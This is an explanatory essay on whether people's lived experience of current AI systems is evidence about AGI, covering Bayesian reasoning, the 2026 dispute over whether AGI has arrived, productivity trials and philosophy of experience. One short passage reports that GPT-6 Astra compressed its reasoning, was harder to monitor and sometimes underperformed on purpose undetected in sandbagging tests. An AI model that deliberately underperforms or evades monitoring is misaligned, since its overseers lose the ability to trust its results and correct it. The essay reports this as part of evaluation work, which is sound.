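# Whether lived experience can supply evidence about AGI when no one has experienced it

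## The question and the argument behind it

Lived experience is what a person knows from going through something rather than from reading about it, hearing about it or working it out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Many people base their opinion of AGI on their lived experience of the AI systems they already use, but it is unclear whether that experience provides any evidence about AGI.

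In a typical version of the disagreement, a translator who has worked with AI every day for three years hears a warning that AGI could be dangerous. "Nothing I have seen AI do makes me fear it," she says. Her brother answers that nobody has seen AGI. He doesn't dispute her account of those three years, which she knows far better than he does, but he thinks it describes the AI she has used, not the AGI the warning is about.

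His reply applies equally to people whose experience, also of present-day systems, has led them to the opposite view. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes acquaintances who came to expect AGI eventually, some of them because AI could demonstrably automate much of their own jobs.

### Where the phrase comes from

"Lived experience" sounds redundant in English. McIntosh and Wright (2018), in *Exploring what the Notion of 'Lived Experience' Offers for Social Policy Analysis*, ask what any experience would be if it were not lived. The oddity comes from translation. German has an everyday word for experience, *Erfahrung*, and a rarer one, *Erlebnis*. According to Smith (2025), in *The Conceptual History of Erlebnis*, the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) more or less coined *Erlebnis* as a technical term. The related verb suggests living something through to completion.

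Dilthey wanted to give the humanities their own foundation, without borrowing the methods of natural science. He thought that deriving Goethe's passions and poetry from the structure of his brain could not make his life more intelligible. Dilthey defined a lived experience as a "distinctive and characteristic mode in which reality is there-for-me". His own example is grief. A psychologist can list the symptoms that follow a death, but grief also colours the mourner's present, makes parts of her past stand out and changes how the future looks to her.

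He also held that what people express of their lived experience is truthful or untruthful, rather than true or false. The mourner may be sincere or pretending. This bears on the translator's case because a prediction about a machine can be sincere and still wrong, so it has to meet a different standard.

In French the phrase became *expérience vécue*. Simone de Beauvoir used it as the title of the second volume of *The Second Sex* (1949), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone de Beauvoir* credits the philosophers Husserl and Heidegger with influencing her interest in the idea. According to McIntosh and Wright, she started from the details of her own life and other women's accounts and looked for what they had in common, instead of assuming a social structure at the outset. She treated such accounts as open to correction. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Simone de Beauvoir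 and the perversion of 'lived experience'* recalls her argument that women in a sexist society misrecognise their own emotions and bodies.

The anti-colonial thinker Frantz Fanon titled a chapter of *Peau noire, masques blancs* (1952) "L'expérience vécue du Noir". Smith finds three elements in Fanon's use of "expérience vécue" (lived experience): the racist structure of the surrounding society, the way that structure shapes how a Black person's life unfolds, and what the person does to the society in return. A list of facts about colonial rule would not show how these elements are connected.

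Today the phrase "lived experience" is used largely in public policy, often in the form "experts by experience". McIntosh and Wright mention Lived Experience Panels at British NHS trusts and the Scottish Government's Social Security Experience Panels. O'Connor and Bennett study those Scottish panels in *Lived experience as evidence in anti-poverty policy making*, and distinguish practice driven by social movements from practice driven by government. The Wales Centre for Public Policy's *Lived experience in disability policy making* (2024) lists lived experience as a type of evidence alongside research, professional and tacit knowledge. In *What is 'lived experience'?*, Casey cites a brief in which the US health department says that people with lived experience have "valuable and unique expertise".

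Some researchers who take the idea seriously still have doubts about it. Kara (2022, *The value and limitations of lived experience*) has worked for clients who hired her for her lived experience, both as a carer and as a disabled person. She prefers the phrase "experts by experience" but finds the concept flawed. Unlike expertise in plumbing, she argues, it rests on categories such as "disability" that cover far too much. Smith objects to scholars who treat having undergone something as unquestionable expertise in it. *At the Cost of Solidarity* (Casey, 2021) connects such claims in activism to a version of standpoint theory, the view that people in some social positions can come to know things about society that others tend to miss. The historian Joan Scott, whom McIntosh and Wright quote at length, goes further and holds that scholars need to explain experience, and so cannot use it as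 the foundation of their explanations.

The brother's objection is different from these doubts, and he could hold it while accepting everything that the keenest supporter of experience panels believes. A benefits claimant has something to tell the Scottish Government because she has been through the benefits system. He objects that there has been no AGI for anyone to experience.

### Four ways to experience AGI

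"Nobody has experienced AGI" can mean several things, and people slide between them.

The claim that no one has experienced AGI might mean that nobody has *been* an AGI. If there is anything it is like to be such a system, only the system would know it first-hand, as the mourner knows her grief. The translator doesn't claim such knowledge of present AI, and her brother doesn't ask her for it.

More often people mean *using* one, that is, giving it work, reading the results, and finding out where it fails. The translator has done this with present-day systems for three years.

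A person could also *live in a society that has* an AGI without using it herself. She would encounter its effects in wages and prices, in what her children's school expects of them, and in the news. Similarly, many people who have never flown know something about living in a world that aviation has changed.

Another kind of experience is *undergoing the consequences*. Someone might lose a job to an AGI, or recover from an illness thanks to a drug it designed, without ever learning that an AGI was involved. Consequences can also lag, so a person might use an AGI for years, in a society full of them, before a disputed consequence appeared or failed to appear. If AGI caused human extinction, the gravest consequence people warn of, nobody would be left who had lived through it.

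The benefits claimant has used the system and lived with its consequences, so people on an experience panel usually have both kinds of experience. The translator is speaking from experience of using AI, but her lack of fear is about consequences.

### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into two conditions: the system has to be capable across many kinds of work, and it has to do that work without a human directing each step. A chess program meets only the second condition, because it can play a whole game without direction but can't do anything else. A system that could draft any document in any profession, but needed a person to approve every sentence, would not be autonomous.

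OpenAI has not kept to one wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman has published new principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

Definitions of AGI vary more widely outside OpenAI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sort them by the choices behind them. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which an AI program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He proposed measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make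 coffee. By contrast, *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) leaves out physical tasks and considers what a system accomplishes, not whether it thinks as people do.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this disagreement comes from the concept of intelligence itself rather than from carelessness. They say intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth counting. OpenAI's Charter counts economically valuable work, so other work, such as raising one's own children, counts for less or not at all.

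The choice of definition affects whether anyone could already have experienced AGI. A system that ran a company's accounts flawlessly but had no body would fail the coffee test, though it might go a long way towards passing Nilsson's. Nilsson's measure is also a fraction that rises gradually, so it gives no obvious date for the start of life with human-level AI. The question is current, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that future observers may see it as the arrival of AGI. Unless a particular definition is specified, "AGI" here broadly means a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work.

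Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI. It means an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field. A system slightly better than human workers at slightly more than half of what the economy pays for could satisfy the Charter's definition of AGI and still be nowhere near superintelligence. So a person could work beside an AGI for a decade and have no lived experience of a superintelligence. People sometimes bring in a third term, "singularity". AGI is a kind of system, but "singularity" traditionally names a period in which machine intelligence improves technology so fast that people struggle to predict what comes next, as Business Standard explains.

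### What makes an observation evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If it is less probable when the hypothesis is true, it is evidence against. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on a person's credence, meaning the probability she assigns to the hypothesis. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

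$$\text{odds after the observation} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose the manager of a small firm wonders whether an AI system handles invoices as reliably as an experienced clerk. She puts her credence at 20%, which is odds of 1:4. She gives the system a batch of invoices, checks every one herself and finds no mistakes. She reckons a clean batch had a 60% chance of happening if the system is as reliable as the clerk and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, so her odds go from 1:4 to 6:4 and her credence from 20% to 60%.

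If she had found a mistake, the ratio would have been 40/90, lowering her odds to 1:9 and her credence to 10%. Before checking, she should have given a clean batch a probability of 20% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). A 20% chance of ending at 60% and an 80% chance of ending at 10% average out to 20%, the credence she started with. An observation can therefore raise her credence only if its absence would have lowered it. The same applies to appeals to experience, so if three uneventful years with AI are evidence against the danger, three alarming years would have had to be evidence for it.

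If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is equally probable either way, and her credence should not change, however vivid the observation was.

In three years of daily AI use, the translator has seen nothing frightening. She and her brother can agree about that and still disagree about whether it is evidence against AGI being dangerous. The answer depends on the ratio between the probability of three such years if AGI would be dangerous and their probability if it wouldn't. The translator may feel that if something dangerous lay ahead, she would probably have seen some sign of it by now. Then the ratio is below 1, and her three years count against the danger. Her brother thinks present systems would have behaved the same way at her desk in either case, which makes the ratio 1, so her three years aren't evidence either way.

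Some people reject this Bayesian approach. *AGI isn't close*, an essay written for a prize contest about AI forecasts, contrasts the Bayesian view with one in which knowledge grows through human creativity and error. It also questions whether a contest should limit entrants to the Bayesian view.

### The argument

The brother's one-line reply is short for an argument with two premises.

1. Lived experience is evidence only about what someone has lived through.
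2. No one has lived with AGI.
3. So lived experience is no evidence about AGI.

According to the first premise, lived experience has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any hypothesis about something nobody has lived through, meaning that the experience is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false. This is a strong claim because it covers even experience of things that closely resemble the unlived thing. The premise leaves open what first-hand experience gives a person that a description could not. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience bears on that question.

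"Lived with" in the second premise could mean using an AGI, living in a society that has one, or undergoing its consequences, and the premise could become false at a different time under each reading. The premise also depends on how AGI is defined, so someone who uses Wozniak's coffee test and someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's Charter may disagree about whether the same news makes it false.

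The conclusion is that lived experience supplies no evidence at all about AGI, so even weak evidence, such as a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would contradict it. This applies to both the translator's calm and the alarm of someone who has watched AI take over half of her job. But the conclusion doesn't cover other observations, such as test scores, which a person can use without having gone through anything herself.

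People who accept all three steps draw opposite conclusions from them. Some conclude that claims about AGI are mere speculation, others that these claims must rest on other evidence. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a complaint similar to the first, that talk of AGI lends "a veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI and gives governments an excuse for inaction, although this complaint is more about the effects of such talk than the evidence for it.

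Neither conclusion follows from the three steps alone. To conclude that claims about AGI are "mere speculation", a person must also assume that without lived experience behind it, a claim has no support worth having. Concluding that these claims must rest on other evidence requires assuming that such evidence exists and applies to AGI.

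## Whether anyone has already experienced AGI

Some people now dispute the once uncontroversial premise that no one has lived with AGI. In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists, and in September OpenAI's president said he personally thought so too. If they are right, the translator's brother is wrong that nobody has seen AGI, and his sister may have been using it at work.

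### The case that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make their case about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They give no exact threshold, but they think we can start reasoning about other cases because people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it.

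They look for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each domain). According to Erika Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, a system can meet their standard even if it makes mistakes, fails at some tasks, works quite differently from a human brain and isn't superintelligent. Individual people make mistakes and fail at many tasks, so it would be odd to demand more of a machine.

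Chen and colleagues next argue that people recognise general intelligence in one another from what others say and which problems they can solve, without looking inside their heads, and grow more confident as they see more examples. They assess machines in the same way, against three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people have ever done. They conclude that the best LLMs have reached the expert level, and add that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

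Philosophers call this reasoning inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the possible explanation that best accounts for what one has observed. If a new colleague drafts a good contract, calms an angry client and gets the printer working, general intelligence explains this better than luck or a memorised script. Chen and colleagues think general intelligence is also the best explanation for the range of things LLMs do well.

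Chen and colleagues answer many objections, some of which bear directly on what users have experienced. One is that LLMs lack autonomy, since they mostly act only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks they dismiss the objection too quickly. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and he sees little argument against that view in the article.

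This disagreement matters for the translator even if Chen and colleagues are right. Warnings about AGI often concern systems that pursue goals without waiting for instructions. If an oracle can be an AGI, she could have used AGI every day for years without experiencing the kind of system she was warned about.

Another objection is that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues consider this a bias in favour of humans, and point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, another commenter, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, and some of those tasks involve moving around, so they can't dismiss such tasks merely for being human. But their definition only requires a system to manage almost all cognitive tasks, so one that failed at everything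 physical could still meet it, depending on how one counts the tasks.

LLMs also state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues answer that humans have false memories and cognitive biases, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them from having general intelligence. That seems right, but it leaves out a difference that users notice. A commenter at Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge ends, while he finds an LLM's errors completely unpredictable.

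### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

*Nature* later published a short response. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have changed its meaning. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say current systems fall short of this standard because they lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work.

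They also object to inferring intelligence from performance. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons then sorted pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude from this that pigeons can reason abstractly. A more recent experiment compared how LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria, which the verdicts alone would not have shown. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models still gave confident ratings.

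The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point in the Daily Nous discussion. An enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible typed message would perform as well as an intelligent person without being intelligent. He therefore argues that people who infer intelligence from performance should also consider what they know about how the performance was produced. He compares this to buying an apple. A quick look is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if the shopper knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes.

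Likelihood ratios make Maudlin's argument clearer. If a student with no phone writes a good essay on a topic she has just been given, the ratio in favour of her being intelligent is very high, because an unintelligent person would almost never manage it. A machine without general intelligence is more likely to manage it if it was trained on a vast amount of human writing, so the ratio is lower. The same essay is therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence in an LLM, though this doesn't show that LLMs lack it. How much weaker depends on how well a system without general intelligence could do on problems unlike anything in its training.

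Some of the evidence in the reply is weaker than this argument. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite 2023 studies of which tasks AI could perform in typical occupations, which are old for this field. They also cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. But weak AI and capable AI that firms are slow to adopt would probably both have a small economic effect, so the forecast does little to distinguish between them.

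### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He was more careful in his other remarks that day. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model" and left users to decide whether it met the definition. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. In an interview he went further, saying that for him personally, "I do think we're there."

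OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard notes, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, one of OpenAI's major partners, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He had already said in March, before Astra existed as a product, that AGI had effectively arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test.

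The result people cited most often was Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark matters here because its designers tried to pose problems that a system could not have learned in training. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other.

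The two setups used the same model with a different harness, the software around a model that determines, among other things, what it can remember between requests. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, Astra also kept its internal reasoning between requests, and the software condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning did. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points better than its best result on the Standard harness.

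The lower score is the right one for comparing models, because ARC Prize gives every model the same Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, which compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested on the Standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. There is a case for using the higher score to compare Astra with people, since people keep their train of thought while they play. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness too.

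Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many moves they needed. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. The result counts against the view that LLMs succeed only by recombining what they have already seen. It also weakens the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that current systems generalise poorly to unfamiliar problems, at least for small games with fixed rules.

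ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system had it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. Astra's results on other tests were less dramatic. On an index by the company Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks, Astra initially scored 61, the same as Sol.

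### How the answer depends on the definition

By the definition that Chen and colleagues use, people have been using AGI since at least early 2026, and the translator is probably one of them. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is harder to meet because it requires a system to outperform people at most paid work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. These scores don't show that Astra meets the Charter's definition. A language model can't pass Wozniak's coffee test because it can't walk into a kitchen.

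Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, holds AGI to a demanding standard. He told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubts that anyone can settle the matter at present, because no definition is stable enough to test against. A philosophy blogger complains in *Turing cycles* (2026) that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" in the *Nature* debate.

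Personal experience can help with some of these questions once a person has chosen a definition. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, considers Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. He asks whether it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and concedes that this excludes most actual jobs. After trying the model on a range of hard tasks, he answers "almost". He calls the model "jagged" because it matches experts in some parts of a task and falls well behind them in others.

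For one of these tasks, he told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this plan. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

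When asked to recreate a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable produced a website that was accurate but that Mollick found joyless. It fixed each problem within minutes when he pointed it out, but didn't notice any of them itself. It also wrote a 182-page research paper on company registration fees that he thinks is close to a real contribution, but it never preregistered the hypothesis and methods as he had asked.

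The brother's argument doesn't rule out this use of lived experience. Mollick used the system, so his report is evidence about it. People who share his definition might reasonably disagree, given the same evidence, about whether "almost" is too generous.

### A version of the premise that survives

The claim that no one has lived with AGI is false under some definitions, true under others and disputed under the rest. An argument that depends on this claim can fail if someone uses a different definition, so it needs a better premise.

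Noema's 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* predicts that people will come to recognise the language models of that time as the first true examples of AGI, much as they now recognise ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. If the comparison is right, people who used those models were in a similar position to ENIAC's operators. The operators had lived experience of a general-purpose computer and could have said a great deal about how to program one. But they had no experience of online banking or a childhood with a smartphone, because they used ENIAC decades before computers changed how most people live.

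The same could be true of everyone who uses AI now. The premise can be restated like this:

2. No one has lived with a superintelligence, or in a society that AGI has long reshaped.

"Long" here means long enough for the disputed effects to appear, or to fail to appear when people expected them. The manager of the small firm could find out within a few months whether an AGI could take over her invoices, but it might take twenty years to find out whether children who learned to write with an AGI's help can think through a hard problem on their own.

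El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk posted on 22 November that superintelligence had unequivocally arrived. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Alpöge released the proof as code that a computer can check. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, report that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had run the check successfully and knew of at least three other mathematicians who had done so. Nobody had formally confirmed the result at that point.

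The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots couldn't do what an untrained eight-year-old can. The robot comparison settles little if superintelligence is a matter of cognitive ability, but the driving example partly concerns how fast a mind learns. A more direct reply to Musk is that a superintelligence has to excel in almost every field, and a proof, even of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, is an achievement in one. Alpöge also worked on the proof with Claude, though he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him towards the end.

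A stronger challenge might come from staff at AI companies, who use systems that nobody else has. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced a proposed solution to another famous mathematical problem, this one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what a different model did. The same caution applies to people who rely on their experience of products they can buy, because more capable systems may exist. If an unreleased system turned out to be superintelligent, a small group of employees would have lived with a superintelligence for a few months. But even they would not have lived in a society that AGI had long reshaped, so the other half of the premise would still be true.

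With the new premise, the argument concludes only that lived experience is no evidence about superintelligence or about a society that AGI has long reshaped. The brother can no longer dismiss everything his sister says about AGI. If the system on her desk counts as an AGI, her three years include some direct experience of how an AGI behaves when given translation work. He can still say that the warning was about more capable systems, which raises the question of transfer, i.e. whether what holds for one AI system will hold for a later one. His reply also assumes that she has interpreted her experience correctly.

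### How well people read the AI they use

Mollick spent less than an hour on the research paper that Fable wrote, and admits that no one, including him, has fully checked its results. Users are often in this position. A person can use a system for years and form a firm impression of it from work she has mostly not verified.

Direct contact can also leave people with false beliefs about what they are dealing with. In a Turing test, a person exchanges messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found in 2025 that participants took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Specialists with better tools also have trouble. OpenAI acknowledged at Astra's launch that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has learned to compress its reasoning, according to Business Standard, and in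 tests designed to make it underperform on purpose, it sometimes did so undetected.

A 2025 trial tested whether AI saved its users time, which ought to be easier for them to judge. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which was run by the nonprofit METR. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who had each worked on a large, established software project, for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from these projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

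Before they began, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would be very different from the 20% saving the developers thought they had experienced.

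These experts were doing familiar work, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Part of the reason may be that a developer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken her without it, so she has to guess. METR's trial used random assignment to replace that guess with a measurement. Screen recordings also showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output, and less typing may have made the time feel shorter.

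The slowdown finding is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and later models are far better at programming. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reports on a larger study that METR began in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no speed-up.

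METR didn't trust these figures, because of a selection problem. Some developers refused to join a study in which they might have to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the study missed much of the benefit. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considered its data a poor guide to how much, and began redesigning the experiment.

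None of this gives the brother a reason to doubt what his sister says she saw. She is in a good position to report whether anything frightening happened at her desk. He has more reason to doubt her if she says that AI has saved her an hour a day, because that is a claim about how long the work would have taken without it. She may once have had a fairly good idea of that from her years of working without AI, but her memory of those years is fading, and a translator who starts work today may never have such memories.

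## What first-hand experience teaches that description does not

The brother's first premise is that lived experience is evidence only about what someone has lived through. If so, his sister's three years with AI are no evidence about AI she hasn't used, even if she has interpreted them correctly. One way to test the premise is to ask what a person learns from going through something that she couldn't learn from a good description. Many philosophers answer that she learns what the thing is like. Standpoint theorists answer that living in a certain social position can help her see how her society works.

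### Acquaintance and description

In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1912) distinguished two ways of knowing a thing. A person is acquainted with something if she is directly aware of it, without inferring anything. Russell was acquainted with the colour of his table and its hardness under his hand. He knew the table itself only by description, as the physical object that caused those sensations. He thought people know one another's minds only by description too. Bismarck's friends saw his face and heard his voice but had to infer what he was thinking.

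By this standard the translator is acquainted only with words on a screen and with her own amusement or annoyance at them, and she infers the rest. She and her brother both know AI only by description, although her knowledge draws on far more contact.

Russell ordered his examples by their distance from acquaintance, or direct experience. He started with Bismarck as his friends knew him, then Bismarck as people know him only from reading. The man in the iron mask came next, who certainly existed but whom nobody can identify. The longest-lived of men came last, because people know only what follows from the definition. A superintelligence is even more remote if none exists yet, because nobody can be sure that anything will ever fit the description.

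Russell also held that people can understand a statement only if they are acquainted with everything that makes it up. He thought they could still think beyond their own experience by combining familiar ideas to describe something they have never met. Anyone who has used a machine and met people cleverer than herself can think about a machine cleverer than any person. Her experience lets her understand a warning about such a machine, but she needs evidence to judge whether it is true.

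### What Mary learned

The best-known argument that experience teaches something special is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* recounts. Mary lives at a time when scientists have discovered every physical fact, and she learns them all, including everything about how people see colour, from lectures on a black-and-white television in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson argued that if she already knew every physical fact and still learned a new fact, some facts aren't physical.

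Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, replied that Mary gains abilities rather than a fact. She can now remember seeing red, imagine it and recognise it. Similarly, someone who has read every book about cycling still has to learn to ride. Jackson later gave up his argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says that the redness of red things could in principle be deduced from enough knowledge of the physical world, even though it doesn't seem that way.

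Lewis said that Mary gains no information. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, thinks nearly everyone misreads this as the claim that knowing what red is like involves no factual knowledge. Lewis used "information" more narrowly, to mean something that rules out a way the world might have been.

That sense is close to the definition of evidence, since evidence also favours some possibilities over others. If Lewis is right, the one thing Mary couldn't have learned in her room is not evidence for or against any hypothesis. She does get evidence when she steps outside, such as that a fire engine is parked there, but someone could have told her that by phone. If Jackson was right the first time, she also learns a fact, but only about what red is like.

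What the translator learned in three years can be divided in the same way. She learned what it is like to work beside an AI all day, and she can't fully convey this to her brother. She also learned how often it ignored her glossary and which jokes it ruined, and she could put all of that in an email. Only the second kind of knowledge could support a prediction about AGI. She may be the only person who has it, but once she sends the email, her brother can use it as well as she can.

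### Becoming a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that what people can't know in advance matters a great deal in big decisions. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), Paul imagines a person who has a single chance to become a vampire. All of her friends have already done it and love their new lives, but they say that no human could understand what it is like. Paul argues that she can't rationally choose by comparing the two lives from the inside, because she knows only one of them.

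Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and changes what they care about. One of her real-life examples is having a first child. Another is a man who was born deaf, is at home in the Deaf community, and is deciding whether to get an implant that would let him hear.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, break an earlier version of Paul's argument into steps:

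1. Some life decisions may lead to an experience that would teach a person what it is like in a way that nothing else could.
2. She doesn't know beforehand what such an experience would be like.
3. If she doesn't know what it would be like, she can't rationally judge how good or bad it would be for her.
4. If she can't judge that, she can't rationally choose between an option that leads to the experience and one that doesn't.
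5. So there are life decisions that she can't make rationally.

Choosing rationally here means following decision theory. For each option, a person gives every possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. She can't do this if some of the values are missing.

The argument would apply to much more than vampires and children. Dougherty and colleagues point out that even accepting a first date has some chance of leading to parenthood, so decision theory couldn't help with that choice either. It also couldn't help a country decide whether to build AGI if its citizens couldn't know what life with AGI would be like. People who wanted to build it and people who wanted to ban it would be equally unable to defend their choice.

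Dougherty and colleagues reject the third step. Knowing how an experience feels is different from knowing how good or bad it is. Most people have never been tortured and don't know what it is like, but they can still be sure it would be terrible. Dougherty and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence a person can use to estimate the value of an experience she hasn't had.

Someone who hasn't had an experience can ask people who have. Suppose a funfair has a Mystery Closet, where visitors have an experience that is new to almost all of them. Thousands have gone in, and all say they greatly valued it. Someone in the queue has excellent reason to think she'll value it too, even though she has no idea what happens inside.

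She can also watch. Anyone who sees a dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging can tell it is having a good time, without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

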